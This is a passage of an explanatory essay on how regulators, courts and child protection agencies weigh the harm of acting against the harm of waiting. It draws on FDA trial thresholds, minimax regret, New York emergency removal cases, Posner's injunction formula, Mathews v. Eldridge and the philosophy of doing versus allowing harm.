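In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that it works and is safe enough. Approving a useless drug is an error of acting that exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting a good one is an error of waiting, and patients can die from either error.

Trials usually control the first error more tightly than the second. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug may have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial, however serious the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimise expected harm to patients. It was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual limit, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, stricter than usual.

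Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version of the paper. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, where 1 is death, using national data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They used these scores as the harm of rejecting a good drug, and set the harm of approving a useless one at 0.07 for every disease, based on the average harm from medical treatment. They also assumed that, before the trial, each drug had an even chance of working.

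Their results follow from the threshold rule. With A at 0.07 and W at 0.71, officials should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if the chance that it works, given the trial results, is above about 9 percent. For prostate cancer, the threshold is nearly 60 percent. In the 2015 version, the calculated limit was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases, including cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6 percent. It was stricter for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer.

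A looser limit would let more useless drugs through. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated a limit of 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, at which about 22 percent of the approved drugs would do nothing, given their other assumptions. They accept this because missing a treatment for a disease that kills almost everyone who has it would do much more harm than approving a useless drug.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted the harm of waiting. A larger trial gives a more reliable answer but takes longer, and patients outside the trial go without the drug in the meantime. They assumed that each extra participant per group added 0.004 percent of the harm of never approving an effective drug. Under that assumption, the best trial had 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. The prostate cancer trial is larger because a wrong decision would affect far more patients,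 and each of them needs the drug less urgently.

Running the calculation backwards shows that the usual standard would suit a disease that affects about 15,000 to 25,000 Americans and has a severity of only 0.02 to 0.04, milder than any of the 25 diseases. Even people who dispute the method can use this result to ask regulators whether they consider a missed treatment so unimportant.

The figures for pancreatic cancer are probably too generous. Montazerhodjat and Lo set W at the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would cure it, but many cancer drugs only extend life by a few months. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden, W would be 0.071, almost the same as A, and officials should approve the drug only if it was more likely than not to work. The best limit also depends heavily on how likely the drug is thought to work before the trial. Raising that chance from 50 to 60 percent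 for a pancreatic cancer drug raises the limit from 27.9 to 51.2 percent.

The FDA has started to consider this approach in a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft keeps 2.5 percent as the usual limit for conventional trials. For trials that combine new data with earlier evidence, it allows other criteria, including minimising the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or failing to approve an effective one. Companies could also consider how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't set a ratio between the two losses.

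Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could estimate the two harms, with officials still making the final decision. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may care much less about side effects than a healthy regulator does. But patients' groups may put too much hope in a new drug, so the board should probably judge how bad each error would be and let others estimate the drug's chance of success.

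### What if nobody knows the probability?

Officials sometimes have no good estimate of p. They could then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But if wrongly doing nothing is even slightly worse than wrongly acting, this rule would have them act however unlikely the action is to be warranted. Economists have criticised such rules since the 1950s.

The economist Charles Manski prefers a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome that was possible. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

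Suppose a new treatment is either better or worse than the old one for everybody, and officials don't know which. They give it to a share q of patients. If it is worse, the regret per patient is qA. If it is better, the regret is (1 − q)W, because the other patients missed out. The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, which happens when:

q = W / (A + W)

If the two errors are equally bad, half the patients should get the new treatment. If W = 4A, four fifths should. If A is 1 and W is 4, the largest possible regret with that split is 0.8, compared with 1 if everybody gets the treatment and 4 if nobody does. Manski (2008) shows in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that when it is unclear which of two policies is better, the rule always favours dividing people between them, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to doing so.

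Manski has applied this to drug approval. He proposes that the FDA let companies sell a promising drug to a limited number of patients while longer trials continue, then widen or withdraw access as the evidence comes in. Some patients would get an effective drug years earlier, and a harmful drug would reach fewer people than under full approval.

The blog Healthcare Economist raises practical objections. Even an expert couldn't say whether 1,000 or 1,200 doses was the right number. If the drug seems to help, officials would struggle to justify withholding it from other patients, and if it might be dangerous, people would ask why anyone was selling it. Insurers might refuse to pay until full approval, and longer trials would make new drugs more expensive.

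The first objection is the weakest, because a rough division still avoids most of the risk of being wrong about everybody. The fairness objection is harder to answer, because similar patients would get different treatment, perhaps by lottery, and some people would find that unacceptable even if it limited the total damage.

Dividing people also requires a group, so it can't help a judge decide whether to release a single prisoner. Even with a group, officials learn little from releasing one prisoner in five at random unless the cases are alike. Minimax regret still requires comparing A and W. It replaces the probability with a list of possibilities, so using it can mean ignoring useful evidence about which possibility is more likely.

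Other rules have problems too. A common minimum standard for a decision rule is that no other rule does better on average whatever the facts turn out to be. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that every decision rule, "no matter how exotic", meets this standard in a broad class of problems where even unlimited data would not settle which treatment is better. In those problems, we can rule out very little mathematically until someone decides what to care about. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, still favours minimax regret, partly because he thinks policy analysts often rely on strong assumptions to produce precise estimates.

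### Can losses be compared if money can't replace them?

All of these rules need a ratio between A and W. Some people doubt that such a ratio exists when the losses are a childhood with one's parents and a childhood free from abuse. This doubt is different from the claim that neither loss can be compensated.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Theories of compensation* (2010) that the moral function of compensation is to put right what would otherwise be a wrongful injury. He distinguishes two kinds. The first helps people pursue the same aims as before, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. The second offers them something different. If someone's child dies, money for a holiday might add some pleasure to their life but can't help them raise that child. Goodin considers the second kind inferior because people care about their particular projects and relationships,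 not only about how well off they are overall.

Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, argues that compensation may fail when people lose a homeland, because its history, personal meaning and sacredness make it irreplaceable. One reply is that a payment can still convey regret and apology, which Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes from only making up for a loss. An apology may repair part of the wrong, but it doesn't bring back what the person lost.

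People can compare two losses even when neither can be compensated. No payment makes up for the death of a child, but losing two children is worse than losing one. Losing a hand is worse than losing a fingertip, though a surgeon may be unable to restore either. When both errors cause the same kind of loss, such as deaths from sepsis and deaths from a reaction to antibiotics, officials can often compare them by counting.

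Losses of different kinds are harder to compare. Sunstein describes some environmental losses as incommensurable, meaning they differ in kind from money and from one another. People value a species, a beach and a friendship in different ways, and putting all three on one scale misrepresents how they care about them. But Sunstein doesn't think these goods are infinitely valuable, and officials can't work out how cautious to be from this idea of irreversibility alone. If acting and waiting would both destroy something unique, uniqueness is no reason to prefer one over the other.

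The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a way to understand such choices in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Suppose an official thinks hard about a child's case and judges that neither removing the child nor leaving the child at home would be worse. Then the foster family offers a slightly bigger bedroom. If the two options had been equal, this small improvement should make removal better, but most people would say it doesn't settle the choice. So the options weren't equal, even though neither was better.

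Chang argues that the two choices can be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If the foster home were so bad that staying with the family was clearly better, the choices would be comparable. In her view, a small improvement of one kind can't make comparable things incomparable, so the choices must still be comparable after a series of small improvements turns that home into the decent one in the official's case. The philosopher Joseph Raz, by contrast, holds that some pairs of goods can't be compared at all, and one might conclude the same about these choices.

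Critics reply that arguments made of many small steps are unreliable. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing all of them doesn't. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in these cases, just as it is vague when a man becomes bald. Donald Regan thinks one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, and people just can't tell which. Chang replies to Broome that an arbitrary choice of words can settle a vague case, but someone facing two very different careers would still feel that a real question remained. She replies to Regan that the puzzle can arise even when people know everything relevant, as when they compare how much they enjoy two drinks they have just tasted.

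It matters little who is right when setting an approval rule, because officials can use a range of ratios on any of these views. Regan holds that there is an exact ratio that nobody knows, while Broome holds that several ratios are acceptable. If the losses are on a par, there is no exact ratio, but people can still reject extreme ones, since a child's death is plainly worse than a day apart from parents. Officials would have no range to use only if the losses were completely incomparable.

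### Deciding with a range or a ranking

Suppose a panel agrees only that wrongly leaving a child at home is between half as bad and four times as bad as wrongly removing one. The threshold for removal then lies between 20 and 67 percent. If removal is more than 67 percent likely to be warranted, every ratio in the range favours removing the child over never doing so. If it is less than 20 percent likely, every ratio favours leaving the child at home. The panel can't settle the cases in between this way, but its members no longer need to argue about the others.

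A range can also be enough to decide whether to require review. The reviewer described earlier catches 60 percent of unwarranted actions and blocks 5 percent of warranted ones. If half of the proposed actions are warranted and the harm has a 1 percent chance of occurring during the window, review is the best choice at every ratio in the panel's range. If 90 percent are warranted and that chance is 20 percent, acting at once is best throughout the range. But if 90 percent are warranted and the chance is 1 percent, review is best only if W is less than about 1.12 times A, so the panel would have to narrow its range to decide.

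Ranking the two errors is sometimes enough to decide between them. If people agree only that the error of waiting is at least as bad as the error of acting, they should prefer acting to doing nothing whenever p is above 50 percent. If p is 90 percent and the risk during the window is 2 percent, the same ranking shows that acting at once is better than review.

Officials can also work out the ratio their past decisions imply. If a child protection agency removes children only when it is at least 80 percent sure that removal is warranted, it treats a wrongful removal as four times as bad as wrongly leaving a child at home. Its staff may accept that ratio or be surprised by it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that even doctors have no agreed way to set such thresholds, despite repeated attempts to measure them.

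In the remaining cases, if one person bears both risks, it may be best to let that person choose. A patient can decide whether to risk a clot or a bleed, so nobody else has to weigh one against the other. But when a judge decides whether to release a dying prisoner who may still be dangerous, the risks fall on different people. Release may harm a stranger, and refusal harms the prisoner. Neither of them can fairly weigh the risks for the other, so an official has to do it for both.

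## How do courts decide when acting and waiting both risk irreparable harm?

A caseworker who suspects that a child is in immediate danger may have only hours to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting. American law normally requires a judge's approval before officials take a child from an unwilling parent. Officials can act first in an emergency, and courts have had to decide what counts as one. Judges face a similar choice when one side in an ordinary lawsuit wants an order before trial, or when an agency wants to stop someone's benefits without a hearing. People, not machines, made all the decisions described here.

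### When can officials take a child without a court order?

In *Tenenbaum v. Williams* (1999), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described the state's rules for removing a child from their parents. A caseworker can ask the parents to consent in writing to a temporary removal. If they refuse, or nobody can find them, the caseworker can ask a family court judge for an order. The agency can also file a petition accusing a parent of abuse or neglect, and a judge can then order the removal at a hearing. A caseworker may take the child without consent or a court order only if the child is in imminent danger and there is too little time to apply for an order. In that case a judge reviews the removal afterwards, at a hearing held no later than the next court day after the agency files its petition.

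In January 1990, Sarah Tenenbaum, a five-year-old who rarely spoke outside her home, woke up crying in her kindergarten class in Brooklyn. Her answers to her teacher's questions, mostly nods and gestures, suggested that her father was hurting her, and she pointed to the groin of a doll. The school reported this on a Friday. Two caseworkers visited that evening, saw no marks on her and left her at home for the weekend, without telling her parents that anyone suspected sexual abuse. At noon on Tuesday, a caseworker took Sarah from school to a hospital, where two doctors examined her and found no evidence of abuse. Her parents got her back that evening.

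The city admitted that it could have obtained a court order within a day. The caseworker's supervisor said it was standard practice to remove a child first and go to court later, if the agency decided to keep the child. The Second Circuit held that there is no emergency if officials have enough time to seek an order without endangering the child, and that a jury could find they had enough time in Sarah's case. It also upheld awards of $15,000 to Sarah for the unauthorised medical examination and one dollar to each of her parents.

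The test depends on the chance that the child will be harmed while caseworkers wait for approval (d in the formula for review). If d is close to zero, caseworkers must ask a judge first. The court said that a mere possibility of danger isn't enough for them to act alone, but it didn't say how high d must be.

Judge Jacobs dissented, arguing that an emergency depends on "the child's peril, not the case worker's schedule or the court's calendar". He also objected to how the majority counted the available time. The supervisor said he made his decision on Tuesday morning, a few hours before the removal, but the majority thought a jury could find that he made it on Monday. Jacobs feared that an official who took an extra night to think, or dealt with a more urgent case first, could be liable for not using that time to go to court.

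He predicted that caseworkers would protect themselves by getting an order every time, and that some children would stay too long with their abusers. Caseworkers could be sued for removing a child too hastily, but the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *DeShaney* protected them from suits for leaving one at home. Applying for an order could also endanger the child, because New York generally requires caseworkers to ask the parents for consent first, which warns an abuser. The majority replied that it had not held that the Constitution requires officials to notify the parents.

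A court's opening hours determine how long a child has to wait for an order, though Jacobs is right that they have nothing to do with how dangerous a home is. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that New York City's caseworkers could file petitions only between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays. A caseworker who finds a child in danger at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday can file at once, but one who finds a child in the same danger at 4 p.m. on a Friday has to wait 65 hours. Acting without an order could therefore be right on Friday and wrong on Tuesday. The majority's test allows for that difference, unlike a definition based only on the danger.

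His point about incentives is harder to answer, though caseworkers may also face pressure in the opposite direction. WNYC's *Queens mother sues New York City over removal of baby* describes a lawsuit by Meredith Trainor, whose 11-month-old daughter spent five days away from her after an emergency removal. Trainor claims that the city's child protection agency, to protect its reputation, pressures its staff to remove children when there is no emergency.

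### A newborn whose father nobody had accused

The Second Circuit used the same test to decide much of *K.W. v. The City of New York* (May 19, 2026), a case about a six-day-old boy. A trial judge had dismissed the case at an early stage, so the appeals court had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, and its ruling doesn't establish that they are.

According to the complaint, the baby, K.A., went home from hospital with his father, K.W., in March 2017. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) suspected the mother of abusing or neglecting her ten other children, all of whom had different fathers. When K.A. was five days old, a caseworker inspected the father's home, left the baby there overnight and told K.W. to bring him to the agency's office the next day. Staff there separated the two without giving K.W. a chance to say goodbye, then told him they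 were removing his son as an emergency because of the mother's history.

The agency petitioned the court later that day, accusing only the mother. It left blank the parts of the form for explaining why there had been too little time to get an order. A judge approved the removal, finding that K.A. had no suitable relative to live with, and didn't mention in the order that his father had been looking after him. K.A. spent nearly three years in foster care. His father could at first see him for only a few supervised hours a week and had to complete parenting classes, although the agency never claimed that he was unfit.

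The Second Circuit held that, if all this is true, the caseworker violated K.A.'s constitutional rights to be free from unreasonable seizure and to a fair procedure. The agency could have asked a judge for an order after the home visit, the next morning, or while the baby was in its office, where he was in virtually no danger. When it did ask, it got an order within hours. The Second Circuit rejected the city's argument that this order also justified the earlier removal, because the family court judge had never considered whether there was time to wait.

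The caseworkers in Sarah Tenenbaum's case had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violate a clearly established right. The caseworker in K.W.'s case did not have this immunity, because *Tenenbaum* had established the right in 1999. But K.W. lost his own claim that he never had a fair hearing. He missed the deadline to sue, which was three years after the removal and less than three months after he got his son back. The court also upheld the dismissal of the claims against the charity that ran the foster home.

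Caseworkers held K.A. without an order for only a few hours, so nearly all of the separation came after a judge had approved it. If they had gone to court a day earlier with the same petition, the judge would probably have signed the same order, and K.A. would have spent just as long in care. The Second Circuit held that the order didn't protect the caseworker, who had allegedly left out facts about the father deliberately or recklessly. A judge who hears only the agency's account, without the most important fact, is unlikely to catch the agency's mistake.

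Caseworkers in other states may have more protection. In September 2026, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey ruled on claims against caseworkers who had taken three children from their mother without an order. In *O'Bryant v. New Jersey Division of Child Protection and Permanency*, the court upheld a lower court's dismissal of most of the claims on qualified immunity grounds, but allowed a claim about the caseworkers' entry into the home (Chung, 2026). Immunity doesn't mean that a removal was lawful, since officials also have it when the law was unclear at the time.

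### How often do judges send the children home?

Nine days after the ruling for K.A., several families brought a class action to stop New York City from routinely using emergency removals. They say that in one case, caseworkers took a mother's children less than two hours after agreeing in court that she would bring them to the agency's office the next day. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Parents and Children in NYC File Class Action Lawsuit* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side, claims that over half of all removals are emergency removals, and that in over a quarter of these, the judge at the first hearing finds no justification for keeping the child in state custody.

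In Bamberger's *Lawsuit claims ACS abuses emergency powers to take kids away*, an agency spokeswoman responded that staff consider an emergency removal only when they have ruled out every other option and there is no time to get a court order. She also said that children stay at home in more than 97 percent of child protection cases. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how many of the emergency removals were real emergencies.

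The claim that about half of removals are emergencies matches the city's monthly reports, but the percentage depends on which children are counted. ACS counts the children whom judges placed in its custody at the first hearing. Of the 1,740 such children in 2025, caseworkers had already removed 53.7 percent as emergencies. The share was 58.2 percent in January and February 2026 (ACS, 2026). These counts leave out children whom caseworkers removed in an emergency but a judge then sent home or to a relative. With those children included, there were 1,397 emergency removals in 2025 and about 800 that a judge ordered at the first hearing, so about 63 percent were emergencies.

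ACS's *Child Welfare Indicators Annual Report CY 2025* gives the outcome of the first hearing for all 1,397 children:

| Outcome at the first hearing | Children | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the city's custody | 1,016 | 72.7% |
| Went to a relative or other suitable person | 65 | 4.7% |
| Went to the accused parent | 115 | 8.2% |
| Went to the other parent | 172 | 12.3% |
| No order yet | 29 | 2.1% |

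Judges therefore released 287 children, or 20.5 percent, to a parent. The plaintiffs' figure of over a quarter fits the 27.3 percent who did not stay in the city's custody, but that group also includes children who went to relatives or were still waiting for an order. A week after the agency filed its petitions, 287 children were again with a parent, and the number in the city's custody had risen to 1,058.

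The 20.5 percent isn't an error rate either. Of the 115 children who went back to the accused parent, 113 did so under court supervision, which may have made a dangerous home safe enough. Another 172 children went to the other parent. If that parent lived elsewhere, the judge may have agreed that the child had to leave the accused parent. But some of these children may have been in K.A.'s position, living with a parent whom nobody had accused.

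Some of the 1,016 children who stayed in custody may also have been removed unlawfully. At the first hearing, the judge decides where the child should live now. A child can need protection even if the caseworker had time to ask a judge first, and the statistics don't show how often that happened. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the agency can typically get an order within a few hours. If so, many of these removals could probably have waited for one.

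The figures also bear on Jacobs's prediction. Twenty-six years after *Tenenbaum*, caseworkers in New York City still carried out nearly four emergency removals a day, so they don't always seek a court order first. The count doesn't show whether fear of a lawsuit led them to leave other children in danger.

### Why Sweden's figure is not a catch rate

In Sweden, judges almost never end a child's emergency placement before ruling on the full case. Helénsdotter reports that the local committee had taken the child into emergency care in 80 percent of the cases studied. The committee must then inform the court within a week, and a judge can end the placement. Judges did so in 0.6 percent of the sample, typically because the committee had made an administrative error.

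The 0.6 percent is a share of all cases, including the warranted ones, so it isn't the share of mistakes that judges caught. It implies that judges ended roughly seven or eight of every 1,000 emergency placements. If only ten of those 1,000 were unwarranted, the judges may have caught most of them, but if 200 were, they caught very few. They may also have ended some warranted placements, since a child can be unsafe at home even when there was an administrative error in the case.

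The figure also leaves out mistakes found in other ways. For example, the data don't include petitions that a committee withdrew after learning something new. The main check comes later, at a hearing that the court must hold within two weeks, and judges refused 11 percent of the petitions they ruled on. New York's figures are outcomes of hearings, so comparing them with Sweden's 0.6 percent doesn't show which country's officials make more mistakes.

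### Orders before a trial

The families in the New York class action want to prevent future removals because they say money isn't enough to make up for the harm. But a lawsuit can take years. Someone who can't wait that long can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that makes the other side do something, or stop doing it, until the court decides the case.

The judge has to rule before hearing all the evidence. Wrongly refusing the order can cause the plaintiff irreparable harm before the trial, and wrongly granting it can do the same to the defendant. Harm is irreparable in this context if the final judgment can't put it right, so even a permanent loss doesn't count if damages would fully make up for it.

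American judges traditionally consider how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm, how that harm compares with the harm to the defendant, and the public interest. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner put the central comparison into a formula. A judge should grant the injunction if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. This formula is the threshold rule from medicine in another form, with Hp as the harm of wrongly waiting and Hd as the harm of wrongly acting.

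In that case, Hospital Products, which made surgical staplers, had tried to end its contract with a distributor, American Hospital Supply. A judge ordered the manufacturer to honour the contract until the trial, and Posner's court upheld that order.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the distributor has a 40 percent chance of winning. It would lose $3 million without the order, the manufacturer would lose $1 million with it, and neither could recover the money later. The expected harm is $1.2 million (0.4 × 3) if the judge refuses the order and $0.6 million (0.6 × 1) if the judge grants it, so the judge should grant it even though the distributor will probably lose the case. But if the distributor could recover $2.5 million in damages after the trial, only $0.5 million of its loss would be irreparable. The expected harm of refusing would fall to $0.2 million (0.4 × 0.5), and the judge should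 refuse.

Judges can reduce the harm an injunction does to the defendant by making the plaintiff provide security, which pays the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. This works for lost sales, but if an injunction wrongly stopped caseworkers from removing a child, and the parents then injured the child, no payment would make up for the injury.

Judge Luther Swygert dissented in the stapler case. Posner had said that the formula only summarised the traditional test and that judges didn't have to put numbers into it, so Swygert asked why the courts needed it at all. He thought judges had to weigh things nobody can quantify, and he feared that lawyers and judges would rely on the formula instead of thinking about the case. The law professor Linda Mullenix also criticised the formula in a 1987 article, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*.

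Swygert's worry about false precision is reasonable, but a judge can use the formula without exact numbers. In the first version of the example, the order is justified if the distributor's chance of winning is above 25 percent, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether it is 40 or 60. A bigger problem is that the judge has to estimate P when the evidence is thinnest. The formula can't correct for missing information, such as a father who isn't mentioned in a petition.

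The Supreme Court later made injunctions harder to get for plaintiffs with a weak claim but a great deal to lose. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effect of naval sonar on whales, it held that plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Read strictly, this test would rule out the order in the example, because a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance isn't likely to win. Appeals courts disagree about whether a very serious harm can still make up for a weaker case.

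### Must a hearing come before an agency stops someone's benefits?

Delays by officials harm people who apply for disability benefits. People who already receive a benefit risk having officials wrongly stop it. A hearing before the benefit is stopped protects them, and the government bears most of the cost of waiting because it keeps paying some people who no longer qualify.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that New York City must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The city had let them object in writing beforehand, but offered a full hearing only afterwards. Welfare recipients have almost nothing else to live on, so someone who wrongly loses the payments may be unable to buy food or pay rent while waiting for a hearing, and money that arrives months later can't undo that. The Court accepted that the government would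 lose money by paying ineligible people for longer, but thought the government could limit this cost by holding hearings quickly.

Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that if the government couldn't easily stop payments, it would investigate new applicants more thoroughly before paying them anything, and some people in need would wait longer or never receive help. The ruling protects current recipients, possibly at the expense of applicants.

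Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. Officials had told George Eldridge that his medical records showed he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but they stopped his payments, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court ruled against him by six votes to two, after weighing three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
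2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how many mistakes a further safeguard would prevent;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court thought Eldridge had less to lose than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and he could apply for welfare if he became poor enough. It also thought a hearing would prevent fewer mistakes than in welfare cases, because officials decide disability cases largely from doctors' reports, which they can assess on paper. If he won at a later hearing, he would get the benefits he had missed. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure, his family's furniture had been repossessed, and they had to sleep in one bed.

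The weighing can be numerical, as in the formula for review. Suppose an agency plans to stop paying 1,000 people, 100 of whom still qualify, and that holding hearings first would keep 60 of those 100 from losing their payments. Each hearing costs $200, and the 900 people who don't qualify each receive another $1,500 while they wait, which the agency never recovers. The hearings then cost $1.55 million, or about $26,000 for each mistake prevented. It may be worth spending that much to keep a family from losing its home, but not to spare someone with savings a few months' inconvenience.

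The two sides in the case used different denominators, so they disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Of the people who appealed all the way to a hearing, 58.6 percent won, but officials' decisions were reversed for only 3.3 percent of everyone whose benefits they had stopped. As with appeals against insurers' refusals, neither figure is the true error rate.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court's approach in 1976 for concentrating on the consequences of mistakes and neglecting other reasons for a hearing, such as respect for the person's dignity. A hearing can matter even to someone who loses, because an official has had to listen and give reasons. The Second Circuit relied on a similar idea in K.A.'s case when it quoted *Mathews* on the right to know the case against you and to answer it.

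The three considerations also help explain why a judge must normally approve the removal of a child in advance, while a disability recipient can be made to wait for a hearing. Back pay can compensate a recipient whose benefits were wrongly stopped, but nothing similar can make up for the years a wrongly removed child loses. In an emergency, the third consideration, the government's interest, can outweigh that harm because the interest is then the child's safety rather than money.

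Congress later gave disability recipients more than the Constitution required. Since 1983, recipients who appeal a decision to end their benefits on medical grounds have been able to keep receiving payments until a judge has heard the appeal. If they lose, they may have to pay the money back.

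## Is harm caused by acting worse than harm allowed by waiting?

Posner's formula for injunctions treats equal harms alike, whether a judge would cause them by granting an order or allow them by refusing it. Many people would object, because they believe doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, wrongly taking a child from a safe home could be worse than wrongly leaving one with a violent parent, even if both children suffered equally. Prior approval would then guard against the worse kind of error, an advantage the threshold rule does not take into account.

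### Why doing harm might be worse

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) describes the difference between doing and merely allowing as central to how we understand our own agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Philippa Foot drew the line by how a person is connected to the chain of events that ends in harm. A person does harm by starting the chain or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it or by failing to stop it. In Foot's view, people have a stronger right to be free from interference than to receive help, so a judge may not frame and kill an innocent man to prevent a riot in which five others will die.

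Warren Quinn tried to explain why the right against interference should be stronger. He argued that if other people may injure or kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, you have no real say over your own body, which in effect belongs to the community. Quinn thought that doing harm needs a much stronger justification than allowing it, but not that it is bad in some extra way, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die could still be equally bad.

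Woollard extends this defence. She argues that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if we are protected both from harm and from a duty to give them up whenever someone else needs them. Morality must therefore restrict doing harm and often permit us to allow it.

James Rachels rejected the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it, using a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he suggests that intuitions to the contrary may reflect only prejudice or selfishness. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, also reject the doctrine. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and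 Withdrawing Aid*, asks how the way someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole life.

The bathtub cases prove less than Rachels hoped. Neither man has a justification, so Quinn can agree that they behave equally badly and still hold that killing takes more to justify. Shelly Kagan, another critic of the doctrine, points out that a factor can matter in some pairs of cases and not in others. But McMahan's question is harder to dismiss, especially for an official who expects more people to die with a policy of waiting than without one.

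### How much would the weights change?

Suppose that harm officials do counts k times as much as equal harm they allow. The threshold for acting then rises from A/(A + W) to kA/(kA + W). For Rachels and the consequentialists, k is 1, so the threshold stays the same. Foot, Quinn and Woollard don't offer a number, and Quinn might object to any number, because he was comparing rights rather than amounts of harm. But an official who demands twice as strong a reason for doing harm as for allowing it in effect sets k at 2.

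The effect on prior approval can be large. Take the earlier example, in which the two harms were equal in size and the reviewer had about 42 hours to decide. If only k changes, the results are:

| Weight on harm done (k) | Act without review only if p is above | Longest wait for which review beats acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.8 days |
| 2 | 67% | 9 days |
| 5 | 83% | 35 days |

The middle column compares acting with doing nothing. Doubling k, the weight on harm caused by acting, would give the reviewer nine days, so a defender of slow approval could justify it just by choosing a higher k.

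One reason to keep k low here is that Quinn's argument is about harming one person for the benefit of others. When a social worker considers removing a child, much of the risk of either removing the child or waiting falls on that child. Accepting a risk of one harm to spare the same child a greater one does not treat the child as common property. The parents' claims are different, since removal may wrong them even if it helps the child.

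Officials also have little claim to the permission to allow harm that Woollard defends. A passer-by who doesn't want to spend the afternoon helping a stranger is protecting their own time, whereas a child protection worker is paid to spend that time on children in danger. Woollard's argument still supports a restriction on doing harm, but it doesn't support a personal freedom for the worker to stand by.

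The doctrine also doesn't always favour waiting. When the Bureau of Prisons refused to release Frederick Bardell, its staff kept him in a cell, which was doing something to him rather than leaving him alone, though his sentence may have justified it. If they had released him and he had hurt a child, he would have caused the harm and they would have removed an obstacle to it, which Foot counts as allowing.

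### Is an approval rule like blocking a rescue?

A caseworker who waits for permission to remove a child may only be allowing the abuse, but the people who required permission stopped a caseworker who was ready to act. If that counts as causing harm, any extra weight given to causing harm over allowing it applies to waiting as well as to acting, and may cancel out.

Jeff McMahan's example of a burning building tests the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. Someone jumps from the roof, and a firefighter puts a net underneath and runs off to other work. An enemy of the falling person then pulls the net away. The enemy never touches the victim, but most people would say the enemy kills them. But if a doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others, many people think the doctor lets the first patient die.

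McMahan thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm depends mainly on who provided the protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people who withdraw protection merely allow harm if they provided it themselves and it either needs their continued effort or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise they do harm. Matthew Hanser treats such cases as a separate category, which he calls preventing people from being saved. He considers this no worse than letting them die, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who interferes.

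These tests give different answers for different approval rules. An insurer that delays paying for treatment is withholding its own money, which looks like allowing harm, although the patient may have a contractual right to the payment. A drug regulator that stops a company from selling an effective medicine to a willing patient is blocking help from someone else, which looks more like causing harm. An agency that makes its own caseworkers wait falls between these two cases. If the agency and its staff count as a team, the agency is only withholding its own help.

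Other philosophers place blocking a rescue between doing harm and allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid allowing harm, and more still to avoid doing harm. Suppose harm done counts double and harm from a blocked rescue counts one and a half times. Then k, the ratio of the two weights, falls to 1.33, and the longest worthwhile wait in the example falls from nine days to about four.

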